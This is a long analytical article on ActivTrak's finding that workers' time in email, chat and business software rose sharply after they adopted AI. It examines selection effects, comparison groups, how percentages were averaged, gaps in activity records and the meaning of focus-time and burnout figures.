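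People who had used AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8%. About half of them reported almost no change, while a small group saved more than 20%. Data analysis and drafting were among the tasks with the largest savings. Handling customer complaints was among the few tasks that took longer.

The time people saved had almost no correlation (0.008) with the change in output they reported. If they had used that time to produce more, those who saved the most should also have reported the largest increases in output. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job, doing the same work with less effort. Gabriela Mauch at ActivTrak holds almost the opposite view. She thinks that people immediately fill the saved time with other work.

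But the evidence for leisure is weaker than that for the time savings. Among users, the share of work time spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. That is about half an hour in a 40-hour week, while a 3.8% cut in working time would normally come to well over an hour. Some people may have gone home earlier instead. More than a third of users also said their output had fallen since they began using AI, which is odd if they were mostly doing the same work with less effort.

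American workers report similarly uneven time savings. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 33% of 20,275 workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9% reported saving eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of the hours saved. The sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, so it may overrepresent people who are comfortable with technology, even after the researchers weighted it to match the population.

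Surveys can capture things that ActivTrak's software would not record. A worker can report whether she spent a quiet half hour resting or thinking about a problem, whether a task felt easier, and what work she did away from her computer.

But people are much less reliable at estimating how much time AI saves them. To say that it saves her three hours a week, a worker has to remember how long her tasks used to take, or guess how long they would take now without it. Someone who likes the tool may overestimate the savings. The worker also can't know how much extra time other people spend reading her longer or more frequent messages.

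Surveys and activity records can also disagree when both are accurate. A manager might write each email in half the time and truthfully tell Gallup that she spends less time writing, while her total email time rises because she receives more messages. She might also draft her emails in ChatGPT and paste them into Outlook, which would move some of her writing time out of the email category. To compare the two sources properly, researchers would need to survey the people whose activity they record and ask about the same weeks.

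## Whether AI caused the rise

ActivTrak compared each of its 10,584 adopters before and after they started using AI. This is better than comparing AI users with non-users at a single moment, because it removes lasting differences between people. For example, sales staff may both write more messages than engineers and use ChatGPT more, so AI users could spend more time on email than non-users even if AI had no effect.

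ActivTrak's before-and-after comparison includes the effects of anything else that changed for workers around the time they adopted AI. If a worker took over a team in May and started using ChatGPT the same month, the figure would include all the email that came with the new team. ActivTrak still concluded that "AI is adding to workloads rather than redistributing them." To support that causal claim, the company would need to estimate how much time the same people would have spent in these applications without AI, and it published no such estimate.

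Several other things could have raised the figures over the same months, and some could explain much more of a doubling than others.

### Busier workers may be the ones who adopt AI

ActivTrak's March report gives a reason to suspect selection, meaning that people who choose a tool may differ from people who don't. It describes high-performing employees as the ones adopting AI and doing more, and Altemus writes that they "clearly lead the way". ActivTrak attributes the extra work to AI, but managers tend to give strong employees bigger clients, new projects and promotions whether or not they use AI, and all of these bring more email.

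Workers whose jobs were already growing before they adopted AI distort a before-and-after comparison. High performance alone does not, because someone who was excellent all year has the same advantage in both periods.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found that early adopters of AI produced more than other developers before they adopted it, but that their output was not already growing faster. The study covered 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked staff to double their output of pull requests with AI. Before adopting AI, the early adopters' output was nearly two standard deviations higher than other developers'. Adopters' output was roughly flat in the months before they started using AI, and rose only afterwards.

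ActivTrak could check whether AI caused the rise by publishing email time month by month. If email time was already climbing well before people started using ChatGPT, AI could not have caused the early part of the rise. If it was flat and then jumped, that would be better evidence for the company's view, though still not proof. As He and colleagues point out about their own data, this check misses people who adopt AI and change how they work in the same month. For example, a newly promoted manager may start using a chatbot in her first week to cope with the extra email.

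Some evidence links AI use to busy periods. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Digital Fragmentation and Generative AI Use Across 103 Million Application Events*, analysed second-by-second records from 1,017 employees at eight organisations. People used AI on days when they switched between applications more than usual, and on such days they also tended to spend more time in communication applications. After using AI, they stayed in each application for longer and moved between fewer of them. AI may therefore have helped people get a messy day under control rather than making the day messy.

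But a few busy days can't double an average over 180 days. Suppose a worker spends 40 minutes a day on email, and a rush at work triples that for the first month after she adopts AI. Her average over the 180 days after adoption would be about 53 minutes, a rise of 33%. The rush would have to last more than three months to produce ActivTrak's figure. The busy-worker explanation therefore depends on lasting changes such as new roles and bigger accounts.

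These would also need to be common or very large. If one in ten adopters took on a new role and everyone else's email stayed the same, the movers' email would have to rise to about eleven times its earlier level for the group's total to double. (This assumes that movers and others started with similar email time and that ActivTrak pooled everyone's minutes. If it averaged individual percentages instead, a few extreme cases could matter much more.)

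Adopters do seem to change jobs somewhat more often. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers to official employment records. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, chatbot users were more likely than comparable non-users to have switched occupations. The gap was about 4% of a full-time job per worker. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help people enter jobs they lack experience in. If so, AI causes some of the email that comes with a new job, and job changes are only partly a rival explanation. Either way, a gap of this size over two years can't account for much of a doubling over six months.

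### New hires and growing jobs

New employees are a special case of the same problem. In the first weeks of a job, people attend training, read documents and know few colleagues. Later they get customers, projects and staff who depend on them. They may also start using AI around then, either because their employer gives them an account or because they waited until they felt settled.

If a worker is hired in January and adopts AI in July, the "before" period covers the months when she was learning the job. Her time in email might grow from 10 minutes a day to 50 over the year even without AI.

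The size of this effect depends on how many of the 10,584 adopters were new to their jobs. If a quarter of them followed that pattern and the rest stayed at 40 minutes a day, the group's email time would rise by 31%. That is a large error, but less than a third of the reported rise. ActivTrak didn't publish how long its adopters had been in their jobs, or whether it left out people without a full 180 days of records before adoption. Including those people would also raise recording problems.

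ActivTrak could address most of this by repeating the comparison using only people who had been in the same role for at least two years. If their time in email also doubled, new hires and promotions would no longer be serious explanations.

### Other software that arrives with AI

Many workers start using AI because their employer encourages or supports it. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 93% of workers had tried a chatbot at work when their employer encouraged it and provided both tools and training, compared with about 41% when their employer did none of these.

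Employers usually make other changes when they adopt AI. An insurer might switch on Copilot, replace its phone system with Teams and move expense claims from paper to business-management software in the same spring. Time in that software would rise, and so would time in chat, because staff would have conversations in Teams that they used to have by phone. ActivTrak would record both increases around the date of AI adoption, even if Copilot had no effect on anyone's work.

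This could explain large percentage increases in chat and business software, where some workers may have started near zero. It is much less convincing for email, which almost every office worker already had. The 10,584 adopters were also spread over 376 companies, an average of 28 at each, so a new messaging system at one employer could not change the total much unless that employer supplied an unusually large share of the sample. Many companies would have to introduce new systems, which is possible when so many are buying AI as part of larger software packages.

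A company may also set new targets when it introduces AI. The company that He and colleagues studied called for output to double around the time it introduced Claude Code, an AI coding tool. They estimated that output rose by about 10% across the company after the announcement, separately from the larger rise when individual developers began using AI. For anyone who adopted AI around that date, a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted both increases as effects of AI.

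### Was time in these applications rising anyway?

Office work has been moving into digital tools for decades, so some increase over any six months is unsurprising. In ActivTrak's full sample, for example, collaboration time rose 34% between 2023 and 2025, to 52 minutes a day.

If that growth was steady, it was about 7.5% every six months. The adopters' collaboration time rose by only 5% after they began using AI. The general trend could therefore account for their whole increase on this measure, the only one for which ActivTrak published both figures.

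A 5% rise in collaboration is weak evidence of AI's effect when everyone's collaboration was growing at least as fast. The comparison is imperfect, because growth may have been faster in some months than others and ActivTrak didn't report when its adopters started. AI may also have contributed to the overall trend, since most people in the full sample were using it by 2025.

ActivTrak published no email trend for its full sample, but if email grew at a similar rate to collaboration, the trend would explain only 7 or 8 of the 104 percentage points. The background trend is a good explanation for the collaboration figure but not for the doubling of email, unless the adopters' email was already growing far faster than their colleagues'.

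### How a comparison group changes the answer

Difference-in-differences can remove trends and company-wide changes without anyone having to identify each one. Here is a made-up example in which the adopters' email time roughly matches ActivTrak's result:

| Minutes on email per day | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who adopted AI | 40 | 82 | +42 |
| Similar workers who did not | 40 | 70 | +30 |
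| Difference | 0 | 12 | +12 |

The adopters' email slightly more than doubled. But similar workers without AI also spent 30 minutes more, perhaps because the company replaced a weekly meeting with email updates. The estimate of AI's effect is the difference between the two changes:

(82 − 40) − (70 − 40) = 12 minutes

AI would then account for 12 of the 42 extra minutes, less than a third. If the non-adopters had gone from 40 minutes to only 45, AI would account for 37. ActivTrak's published figures fit either result, because they cover only the first row.

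The "parallel trends" assumption is that the two groups would have changed similarly without AI. It fails if, for instance, the adopters were promoted and the comparison workers were not. The comparison workers therefore need similar jobs, seniority and time at the company, as well as similar email time at the start.

The estimate of AI's effect depends on how much time each group spent on email at the start. If the non-adopters had gone from 20 minutes to 35, their email time would have risen by 15 minutes, or 75%. Subtracting 15 minutes from the adopters' 42-minute increase would leave 27 minutes attributable to AI. Applying the 75% growth instead would take the adopters from 40 minutes to 70, leaving 12 minutes attributable to AI. Neither calculation is obviously wrong. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing comparison workers who start at about the same level, but ActivTrak published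 no minutes for either group.

Finding these workers is hard because most people already use AI. By 2025 only a fifth of ActivTrak's full sample did not use it, and someone who still avoids chatbots may have a very different job. A better comparison is with people who adopted AI later. Researchers could compare a worker who started in March with one who started in October, using only the second worker's records from before October. ActivTrak has three years of data on 163,638 people, so it could probably do this.

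He and colleagues used this kind of design, and their results show how much the choice of comparison can matter:

| Comparison | Change in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 to April 2026, no comparison group | +109% |
| Before and after each developer's adoption, allowing for a company-wide shift after the announcement | +42% |
| The same, allowing for changes in every calendar month | +22% |
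| Adopters against those who had not yet adopted, first method | +14% (borderline) |
| Adopters against those who had not yet adopted, second method | +18% (not significant) |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable. The top one describes output at the end of the study, while the others average over all the months after adoption, when many developers were still learning the tools. For April 2026, He and colleagues' preferred estimate is a rise of 46%. They think the strictest methods understate the effect, because developers used AI more heavily over time and these methods attribute much of the resulting growth to the passage of time rather than to AI. But even their preferred estimate is less than half of the raw increase, which is what an employer who only compared output before and after adoption would have credited to AI.

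A comparison group can also make AI's effect look too small. In the email example, non-adopters may have spent some of their 30 extra minutes reading messages that adopters wrote with AI. If these messages took up 10 of the 30 minutes, and adopters received just as many of them, AI would be responsible for 22 of the adopters' extra minutes instead of 12. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 4% of Danish workers who had never used chatbots reported new work because of them. The figure was 10% among teachers, whose new work was largely monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. So AI does affect non-users, but effects reported by 4% of them don't seem large enough to hide a doubling.

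### Can four minutes of AI double email?

Another reason to doubt that AI caused the rise is that most users spent little time with it. In ActivTrak's full sample, 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or less than about four minutes of a seven-hour day. If a typical user's daily email time rose from 40 minutes to 82 because of AI, each minute in AI tools would have added more than ten minutes of email, on top of the extra time in chat and business software.

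It's possible, but unlikely, that four minutes of AI use caused the rise. Usage doesn't seem to have become much deeper since then. In July, ActivTrak (2026) reported that few AI users had progressed beyond experimenting or getting help with individual tasks.

The 57% describes the full sample, so the 10,584 adopters may have used AI more. ActivTrak could test the argument directly by comparing adopters who spent different amounts of time in AI tools. If AI caused the rise, people who used it for half an hour a day should generally show a larger increase than people who used it for two minutes. Similar increases in both groups would suggest that something else happening around the same time caused the rise.

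Even a clear pattern may not show cause. At the software company, output rose most among the heaviest AI users, but He and colleagues don't treat this as proof that AI caused the increase, since people with more work to do also have more reasons to use AI.

One good defence of ActivTrak's interpretation is that its software may miss much of the AI that people use. According to *AI in the Enterprise*, workers can use Microsoft's Copilot in a separate chat window, in a side pane in Word, or directly in an application, for example to summarise an email thread in Outlook. ActivTrak's software would probably record ten minutes with Copilot inside Outlook as email, not AI. ActivTrak also reported that Microsoft had the most users of any AI provider, though ChatGPT had the most hours. Many people may therefore use Microsoft's tools in ways that the software mostly doesn't count as AI.

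If so, AI use exceeds four minutes, but the email figure also becomes harder to interpret. Some of the extra "email" time would be people using an AI assistant built into their email program. They might not be handling any more messages than before.

The other reply is that time spent using AI is a poor measure of what it produces. As in the rebound argument, a project update that takes 30 seconds to generate can take ten colleagues half an hour in total to read. An AI agent can produce even more from one instruction, because it keeps working after the person has moved on. Spending may measure such use better than time does. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

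Brief use of AI can create a lot of work, but colleagues do most of the extra reading, and ActivTrak's figure covers only the adopters. Brief use would double adopters' own time in email only if their messages drew many replies or they received many AI-written messages from colleagues.

Most chatbot users don't report extra work on this scale either. Among Danish users whose employers had no AI policy, tools or training, Humlum and Vestergaard found that 12% had new workloads because of chatbots. About 5% were doing more of the same tasks, and 8% had taken on new ones. The share with new tasks rose to roughly 18% where employers actively supported AI. The survey dates from late 2024, however. People may also not notice their jobs growing, as the Berkeley field study found, but they would probably notice if their email had doubled.

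The Danish employment records also showed no effect of chatbots on working hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2%. This doesn't contradict ActivTrak's category figures, because people can spend more of the same hours on email. But if time on email had doubled among Danish chatbot users, almost all of the extra time would have had to come out of other work.

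### Two stronger studies from 2026

Two more recent studies of Copilot come closer to separating AI's effect from other causes. In August, Counts and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research compared changes in people's activity in Microsoft 365 as they adopted AI. (This is not the Counts who interviewed Ye for Berkeley.) Among heavier users, actions rose by 7.1% in communication applications and by 21.2% in productivity applications. People also read and organised email less.

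"Heavier" use was still fairly modest. It meant more than 100 uses over 20 weeks, or about one each working day, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions shows how people really use workplace AI*. The team used difference-in-differences, so general growth in the use of Microsoft's software should not affect the result as it could ActivTrak's.

This supports part of ActivTrak's account. People did more in their applications after adopting AI, including more communication. Since they read and organised less email, the growth in communication must have come from other kinds, such as writing messages or using chat.

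But the increase is much smaller than ActivTrak's. If communication actions rose by 7.1% and time on email still slightly more than doubled, each action would have to take about 90% longer (2.04 ÷ 1.071 = 1.90). This comparison is rough, because actions differ in length and the 7.1% covers more than email. Still, it is hard to see why people with an AI assistant would need almost twice as long for each action. AI may not have caused all of the 7.1% either. People chose how much to use Copilot, and difference-in-differences doesn't correct for the possibility that a big project during those 20 weeks led someone both to use it more and to send more messages.

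Rizzo and colleagues (2026) reported in October on more than 12,000 workers they followed through a Copilot rollout. Collaboration time rose across channels. Of the independent studies, this one fits ActivTrak's results best, because it measured time instead of actions and covered more than email.

A rollout also makes some of the rival explanations less likely. When an employer decides when people get the tool, a worker's promotion in the same month is more likely to be a coincidence. Other changes at the company become a greater concern, since employers often introduce new software, training and targets together. The finding makes it more plausible that AI can add to collaboration, but it doesn't support a doubling. ActivTrak's own figure for collaboration was only 5%.

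### Why the Copilot studies disagree

In the earlier lottery experiment, Dillon and colleagues found that Copilot reduced time on email. This seems to conflict with the two newer studies, but all three results could be right.

One difference between the two studies is that Counts and colleagues measured actions, while Dillon and colleagues measured hours. Someone who handles 20 messages a day at 1.5 minutes each spends 30 minutes on email. If Copilot leads her to handle 7% more messages but cuts the time for each to 1.2 minutes, she spends about 26 minutes. The first study would record more communication, and the second would record less time. The studies agree about reading, since workers in the experiment opened fewer emails.

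The result also depends on which channels the researchers counted. A worker who saves 15 minutes a day on email might spend an extra 20 minutes in chat and unscheduled calls, so her total collaboration time would rise by five minutes. The experiment's main results covered email and scheduled meetings, so they would include the saving but not most of the increase.

The number of colleagues with the tool may matter most. Few people in the experiment had Copilot, but in a rollout many get it at about the same time. They can all send more drafts, summaries and requests, and they all receive more. Dillon and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the effects of giving AI to individuals. If this is the main reason for the disagreement, the first users in an office spend less time on email, but AI may take up more of everyone's time once most people have it.

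That would also help ActivTrak's case, since adoption was already widespread in its sample. But 53% of employees used AI even in 2023, so many adopters must have had colleagues who used it both before and after they started. The number of AI-written messages they received would then not have changed suddenly when they adopted AI themselves.

AI can also replace some conversations. MIT IDE, a digital economy research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes data on developers who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They did more tasks on their own and seemed to ask the assistant questions they would otherwise have asked colleagues.

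Researchers at Georgetown and Oxford have registered a field experiment on this question, *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, scheduled to run from July 2026 to February 2027. They plan to compare people working alone and in teams, with and without AI, and to measure how often, and at what point in their work, they consult colleagues and supervisors. For email and chat, the most useful experiment would randomly assign AI to whole offices instead of individuals and measure the time everyone in them spends on messages, including people who never use AI.

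## How large the rise is and how it fits with a shorter workday

ActivTrak reported that after workers adopted AI, their time in every category of application it measured rose by at least 27%. It also reported that the average workday became nine minutes shorter. Both can be true because the two results describe different people and periods. The adopters' own workdays may even have become longer.

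The change in the workday also varies with the workers ActivTrak studies. The previous edition found a 7% shorter workday among 218,900 employees at 777 companies, according to HRTech Edge's *ActivTrak’s 2025 Workplace Report*.

ActivTrak's other figures give a rough idea of how much computer work can fit into a day, and they make it unlikely that the adopters' total computer time grew by 27% or more. More likely, the measured categories cover only part of the day, or the percentages aren't simple changes in minutes.

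### Room inside the workday

The workday, as ActivTrak defines it, contains a lot of time when people aren't working at their computers. In its help pages, ActivTrak divides productive time into focus time, collaboration time and multitasking, which means switching rapidly between work applications. The full sample's average day looked like this:

| Time per day | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
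| Workday | 8h 53m | 8h 44m | −9 min |
| Productive time | 6h 17m | 6h 36m | +19 min |
| Focus time | 4h 15m | 4h 11m | −4 min |
| Collaboration time | 39 min | 52 min | +13 min |
| Multitasking | 1h 23m | 1h 33m | +10 min |
| Rest of the workday | 2h 36m | 2h 08m | −28 min |

ActivTrak published most of the 2025 figures and the changes. The other numbers come from subtraction and are approximate, because the company may not have averaged every measure over the same days.

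Productive time grew while the workday shrank because the rest of the workday fell by 28 minutes. All of the growth came from collaboration and multitasking. In *Part 3* of a guide to the findings, Altemus adds that every quarter of 2025 had more multitasking than any quarter of 2023 or 2024, so the increase wasn't limited to one unusual month.

By 2025, about two hours of the workday still fell outside productive time. ActivTrak reported that 95% of screen time was productive, which leaves about 20 minutes for shopping, social media and unclassified sites. People were away from their computers for the remaining hour and three-quarters.

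Some of that time was lunch and some was work. ActivTrak warns customers that someone who spends hours in face-to-face meetings can seem to miss their productivity goal, because the software doesn't record those meetings unless the employer connects a calendar. If a team replaces a half-hour meeting in a conference room with half an hour of chat, each person's chat time rises by 30 minutes and the workday stays the same length.

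### If every category grew by at least 27%

The rest of the workday is probably too short to absorb a 27% rise in everything. Suppose the adopters started with 6 hours 17 minutes of productive time, like the full sample in 2023, and that the measured categories covered all of it without overlapping. If each category grew by 27%, productive time would reach 7 hours 59 minutes:

377 minutes × 1.27 ≈ 479 minutes

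That is an increase of 1 hour 42 minutes. In an average 2025 workday, it would leave 45 minutes for lunch, other breaks, personal browsing and any work away from the computer. ActivTrak recommends ten minutes of breaks for every productive hour, or 80 minutes for a day like this.

The 27% rise was the smallest. If the adopters had started with 40 minutes of email and 20 minutes of chat, the larger rises in those two categories would add another 54 minutes. Productive time would then reach 8 hours 53 minutes, more than the entire average workday in 2025.

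The fall in focus time makes the 27% rise in productive time even harder to believe. ActivTrak reported in its press release that AI users' focus time fell by 23 minutes a day. The adopters' collaboration time rose by 5%, or about two minutes from a starting point of 39. If their focus time also fell by 23 minutes, multitasking would have to grow by about two hours a day, from 1 hour 23 minutes to almost three and a half hours, for productive time to rise 27%. In the full sample, multitasking rose by only ten minutes in two years. The focus figure may come from a different group of AI users, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

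At least one of the assumptions is therefore probably wrong. The adopters may have started with less computer time than average, for example because many were new to their jobs. Or the measured categories, which ActivTrak didn't list in full, may leave out a large part of the working day.

If the adopters' productive time rose by 19 minutes, as in the full sample, and their time outside the measured categories stayed the same, the measured categories took up at most 70 minutes a day at the start (19 ÷ 0.27). That is less than a fifth of productive time. The categories could have taken up more only if people spent less time on something ActivTrak didn't measure. In that case, the statement that no category fell would be true but would omit a fall elsewhere.

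The percentages might also describe shares of the day instead of minutes. ActivTrak sells customers a before-and-after tool, Impact Analysis, that shows each category as a share of total time. But shares of a whole can't all rise, so this reading also requires the share of something outside the measured categories to shrink.

### How many minutes the percentages could mean

The rises in email, chat and business-management software are much easier to fit into a day if people started with little time in each. These starting points are invented, but the percentages are ActivTrak's:

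| Minutes a day before (email, chat, business management) | Extra email | Extra chat | Extra business management | Total extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 5 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 22 |
| 20, 10, 10 | 21 | 15 | 9 | 45 |
| 40, 20, 15 | 42 | 29 | 14 | 85 |

In the top row, the three rises add up to 22 minutes, close to the full sample's increase in productive time. In the bottom row, people would have to free up almost an hour and a half by taking shorter breaks or doing less of something else.

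Workers plausibly spent little time in business-management software before adopting AI. Many employees open their company's human-resources system only to book a holiday or download a payslip, so doubling their time in it would add little to their workday. A small starting point is less plausible for email, because Microsoft's records in the Copilot lottery experiment showed workers spending about 34 minutes a day just reading messages. If ActivTrak's adopters also started with 34 minutes, a 104% rise would add 35 minutes a day for email alone. However, the experiment covered office professionals at large firms, and the average may be lower among ActivTrak's customers, which include small companies.

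### The collaboration puzzle

Chat rose 145%, but collaboration time, which combines chat with meeting software, rose only 5%. These two figures are difficult to reconcile.

If time in meetings didn't change, chat must have been a tiny part of collaboration before people adopted AI:

chat's share × 145% = 5%, so chat's share ≈ 3.4%

Applied to the full sample's collaboration time, a 3.4% share is between one and two minutes of chat a day, which would have grown to three or four. That seems very low for companies that use Slack or Microsoft Teams. It seems even lower if Teams counts as chat and Zoom as meeting software, as in an example ActivTrak gives, because a company that holds its video calls in Teams would then have hours of meetings in its chat total.

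If people used chat more than this, their time in meetings must have fallen. The table assumes 50 minutes of collaboration a day before AI and 52.5 afterwards:

| Chat before | Chat after | Meetings before | Meetings after | Change in meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 min | 4.2 min | 48.3 min | 48.3 min | None |
| 5 min | 12.3 min | 45 min | 40.3 min | −11% |
| 10 min | 24.5 min | 40 min | 28 min | −30% |
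| 20 min | 49 min | 30 min | 3.5 min | −88% |

A moderate fall is possible. For example, if some companies moved their calls from Zoom to Teams, meeting time would shift into the chat category without anyone sending more messages.

But ActivTrak reported that no category fell. If the Lab measured meeting software, then meeting software and chat each rose by at least 27%, so their combined minutes must also have risen by at least 27%, not 5%. In that case, the published figures can't all be changes in total minutes under the same definition of collaboration.

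Some employers may have redefined collaboration to exclude chat. Including email, as some ActivTrak reports do, would make the puzzle worse, because time in email also doubled.

Multitasking may also explain some of the gap. The glossary for ActivTrak's main dashboards excludes chat from multitasking, but its separate guide to time measurement gives an example of multitasking in which a project manager switches rapidly between email, project software and chat. If the Lab counted quick glances at chat as multitasking, chat time could rise a lot while collaboration time barely changed.

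### Averages of percentages

The Lab's method of averaging could explain more. Suppose one worker's daily email time goes from 60 minutes to 66, a rise of 10%, and another's goes from 5 minutes to 15, a rise of 200%. The average of the two percentages is 105%, almost exactly ActivTrak's figure for email, but their combined time rises only about 25%, from 65 minutes to 81.

The average of individual changes gives both workers equal weight, even though one spends far more time on email. It's a reasonable way to study how individuals change, but a poor guide to how much time a company spends on email.

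Averaging each person's percentage change can also produce a large rise when the total hasn't changed. If one person goes from 10 minutes to 40 and a colleague goes from 40 to 10, their changes are +300% and −75%, which average to about +113%. This happens because no one's time can fall by more than 100%, but it can rise by any percentage if the starting point is small enough. Work often shifts like this, such as when one accountant closes the books this quarter and another does it next quarter, or when a manager spends a month on performance reviews. The average could therefore rise in every category even if AI had no effect.

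This could solve the collaboration puzzle as well. Here are two imaginary workers whose results match ActivTrak's published figures:

| Minutes a day, before → after | Chat | Meetings | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 10 → 42.5 (+325%) | 40 → 10 (−75%) | 50 → 52.5 (+5%) |
| Worker B | 40 → 26 (−35%) | 10 → 26.5 (+165%) | 50 → 52.5 (+5%) |
| Average of individual changes | +145% | +45% | +5% |
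| Change in combined minutes | +37% | −27% | +5% |

In the averages, chat rises 145%, collaboration rises 5% and no category falls, all using the same definition and method. Yet the two workers together spent 27% less time in meetings. Collaboration changes less than its parts because when people chat more, they often meet less, and vice versa.

Averaging individual percentages is probably the best single explanation, because it accounts for both the rises in every category and the small rise in collaboration. There is no direct evidence that the Lab averaged percentages this way, and ActivTrak calculates average AI use differently in its business-intelligence reports, dividing everyone's minutes by the number of users and of days they were active. The Lab may have used that approach for the March study.

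### Uneven recording

The percentages would also be too high if the Lab added up each person's time over each 180-day period and some people had fewer recorded days before they adopted AI. Someone with a weekday job works about 125 days in that time. Suppose her employer installed ActivTrak's software only 12 weeks before she started using AI, giving her 60 recorded days before and 125 after. If she always spends one hour a day on email, her total rises from 60 hours to 125, an increase of 108%.

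Missing days would raise every category at once, much as in ActivTrak's results. If all the adopters had records like hers, time per day would have fallen by about 2% in email and 7% in business-management software, and risen by about 18% in chat. The category with the smallest published rise, 27%, would have fallen by 39%. The 5% rise in collaboration would also make sense if the Lab calculated that figure per day, as ActivTrak's dashboards do. With meetings unchanged, an 18% rise in chat would produce it if chat made up 28% of collaboration time, which is much more believable than 3.4%.

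Some people in the study must have lacked complete records from before they adopted AI. ActivTrak tells customers that their data go back no further than the day they first installed the software. The study's data start on 1 January 2023, so anyone who adopted AI in the first half of that year had fewer than 180 days of earlier activity.

However, the Lab may well have left these people out. Most of the full sample used AI by 2025, but the before-and-after comparison includes only a small fraction of that sample. So few people may have qualified because the Lab required complete records from before and after adoption. The company also advises customers who use Impact Analysis to compare periods of equal length, so its researchers should know about the problem.

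Daily averages would remove most of the error, though ActivTrak's can come out too high. By default, a day counts as active only if someone logs a minimum number of productive hours, but the total still includes hours from days below that minimum. ActivTrak's help page *Insights Configuration* gives the example of an employee who works 40 hours over seven days, only three of which reach a five-hour minimum. The software divides 40 by three and reports 13.3 hours a day. The company recommends a two-hour minimum, which should make such extreme results rare.

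### Changes in software settings

If an employer reclassifies Teams from the meetings category to the chat category, that shouldn't create a false rise in chat time, because ActivTrak also applies the new category to past activity.

ActivTrak does not, however, revise old records when an employer changes the idle-time limit, which is how long the software keeps counting after the last key press or mouse movement. Suppose someone leaves her inbox open during a 30-minute break. Under the default settings, ActivTrak counts up to seven minutes of the break as email time. If her employer removes the limit and she doesn't lock her computer, it could count all 30. Changes like this could raise recorded time in many categories, but a large share of the 376 companies would have to make them at about the time their workers adopted AI, which seems unlikely.

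A change in June 2024 probably had the opposite effect, making the rise look smaller. Since then, ActivTrak has trimmed overlapping activity when someone uses several devices, so that the total doesn't exceed the time they worked. For people who adopted AI around that date, the software may have double-counted some time before adoption but not afterwards.

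## Whether more time in these applications means a heavier workload

Even if time in email did double, people would not necessarily have more work. Press coverage of ActivTrak's findings often conflates how long people spend in an application, how long their workday lasts, how much strain the work involves, and how much they get done. ActivTrak's software records the first two.

An account manager's email time could rise from one hour a day to two after she starts using AI for several reasons. She might be serving 24 customers instead of 12, so she has more work and also gets more done. She might have the same 12 customers but receive long AI-written updates from colleagues, so she has more to read without getting more done. Or she might have spent the extra hour reading the news while she waited for a colleague to prepare quotes, and now that AI drafts them, she spends it writing to customers.

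ActivTrak would report a 100% rise in all three cases. A count of orders could distinguish the first case from the second, and the length of her workday might identify the third. Someone would have to ask her which of them wore her out.

ActivTrak also blurs these distinctions. In March, it described a 5% rise in productive hours during a slightly shorter workday as "more output in less time", but productive hours measure the time people put in, not their output.

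The same goes for the "sweet spot" that several news sites repeated, in which people who spend 7–10% of their hours in AI tools have the highest "productivity", at 95%. The 95% appears to be the share of screen time spent in productive applications, and the full sample also averaged 95%.

### Less focus time and longer weekends

The strongest sign of strain in the March findings is a 9% fall in AI users' focus time, which is time spent on a single task without interruptions, attention shifts or collaboration. The fall amounted to 23 minutes a day, while non-users' focus time hardly changed, according to *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), ActivTrak's press release for the report. The comparison with non-users makes the focus figure better evidence than the one for email, although people who adopt AI may differ from those who don't.

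The report has a second 9% figure that is easy to confuse with this one. The average focus *session*, an unbroken stretch of work, shrank 9% between 2023 and 2025, from 14 minutes 23 seconds to 13 minutes 7 seconds. That figure covers the full sample, including people who never used AI, but Fortune (2026) used it to argue that employees had sacrificed "deep-thinking time" to fit in the tasks that grew after they adopted AI.

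It isn't clear which AI users lost the 23 minutes, or over what period. By 2025, 80% of the full sample used AI. If all of them had lost 23 minutes since 2023 while the others lost none, average focus time would have fallen by about 18 minutes, but it fell by only four. The 23-minute loss therefore probably applies to a smaller group, perhaps the 10,584 people in the before-and-after comparison.

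Losing focus time can be unpleasant, but it can also be a side effect of easier work. Someone who used to spend 40 uninterrupted minutes drafting a report may now spend five minutes on a prompt and ten on corrections, and may welcome the loss of 25 minutes of focus time. ActivTrak suggests that AI may be "absorbing the cognitive load that focus time used to carry". Each switch between a document and a chatbot would probably also count as an attention shift, even if the worker keeps thinking about the same problem.

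Weekend work rose too. In the full sample, productive time per worker on Saturdays rose 46%, from 3 hours 10 minutes in 2023 to 4 hours 37 minutes in 2025. On Sundays it rose 58%, to 3 hours 58 minutes.

These must be averages among people who worked on those days, because few employees work at weekends. ActivTrak's *Employees Are More Productive, Working Shorter Days With Increased Efficiency* (2025), the press release for the previous edition, put the share at 5%. If that still holds, the extra 87 minutes on Saturdays averages about four minutes across all employees in the sample.

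An average like this can also rise when people stop working at weekends. If one person works five hours on Saturdays and another spends ten minutes checking email, their average is 2 hours 35 minutes. Once the second person stops checking, only the first is counted, and the average rises to five hours. ActivTrak wrote that the trend "isn't a story about a small group of workaholics", but it would need to publish how many people work at weekends to show that. It also didn't separate AI users from non-users, so the weekend figures provide little evidence about AI.

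### Burnout risk without asking anyone how they feel

ActivTrak's other figures seem to show less strain on workers. The share of employees at risk of burnout fell 22% between 2023 and 2025, to 5%, and the company concluded that the "burnout crisis has eased". AI users also had 9% more days of "healthy utilization" than non-users.

ActivTrak assigns all of these labels by comparing recorded hours with the employer's goal for productive hours per day. It counts an employee as overutilised if she exceeds the goal by more than a certain percentage, underutilised if she falls short by more than a certain percentage, and healthy in between. It counts her as at risk of burnout if she spends more than 75% of her time over the year overutilised.

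| Share of employees in the full sample | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overutilised | 12% | 7% |
| Healthy | 66% | 75% |
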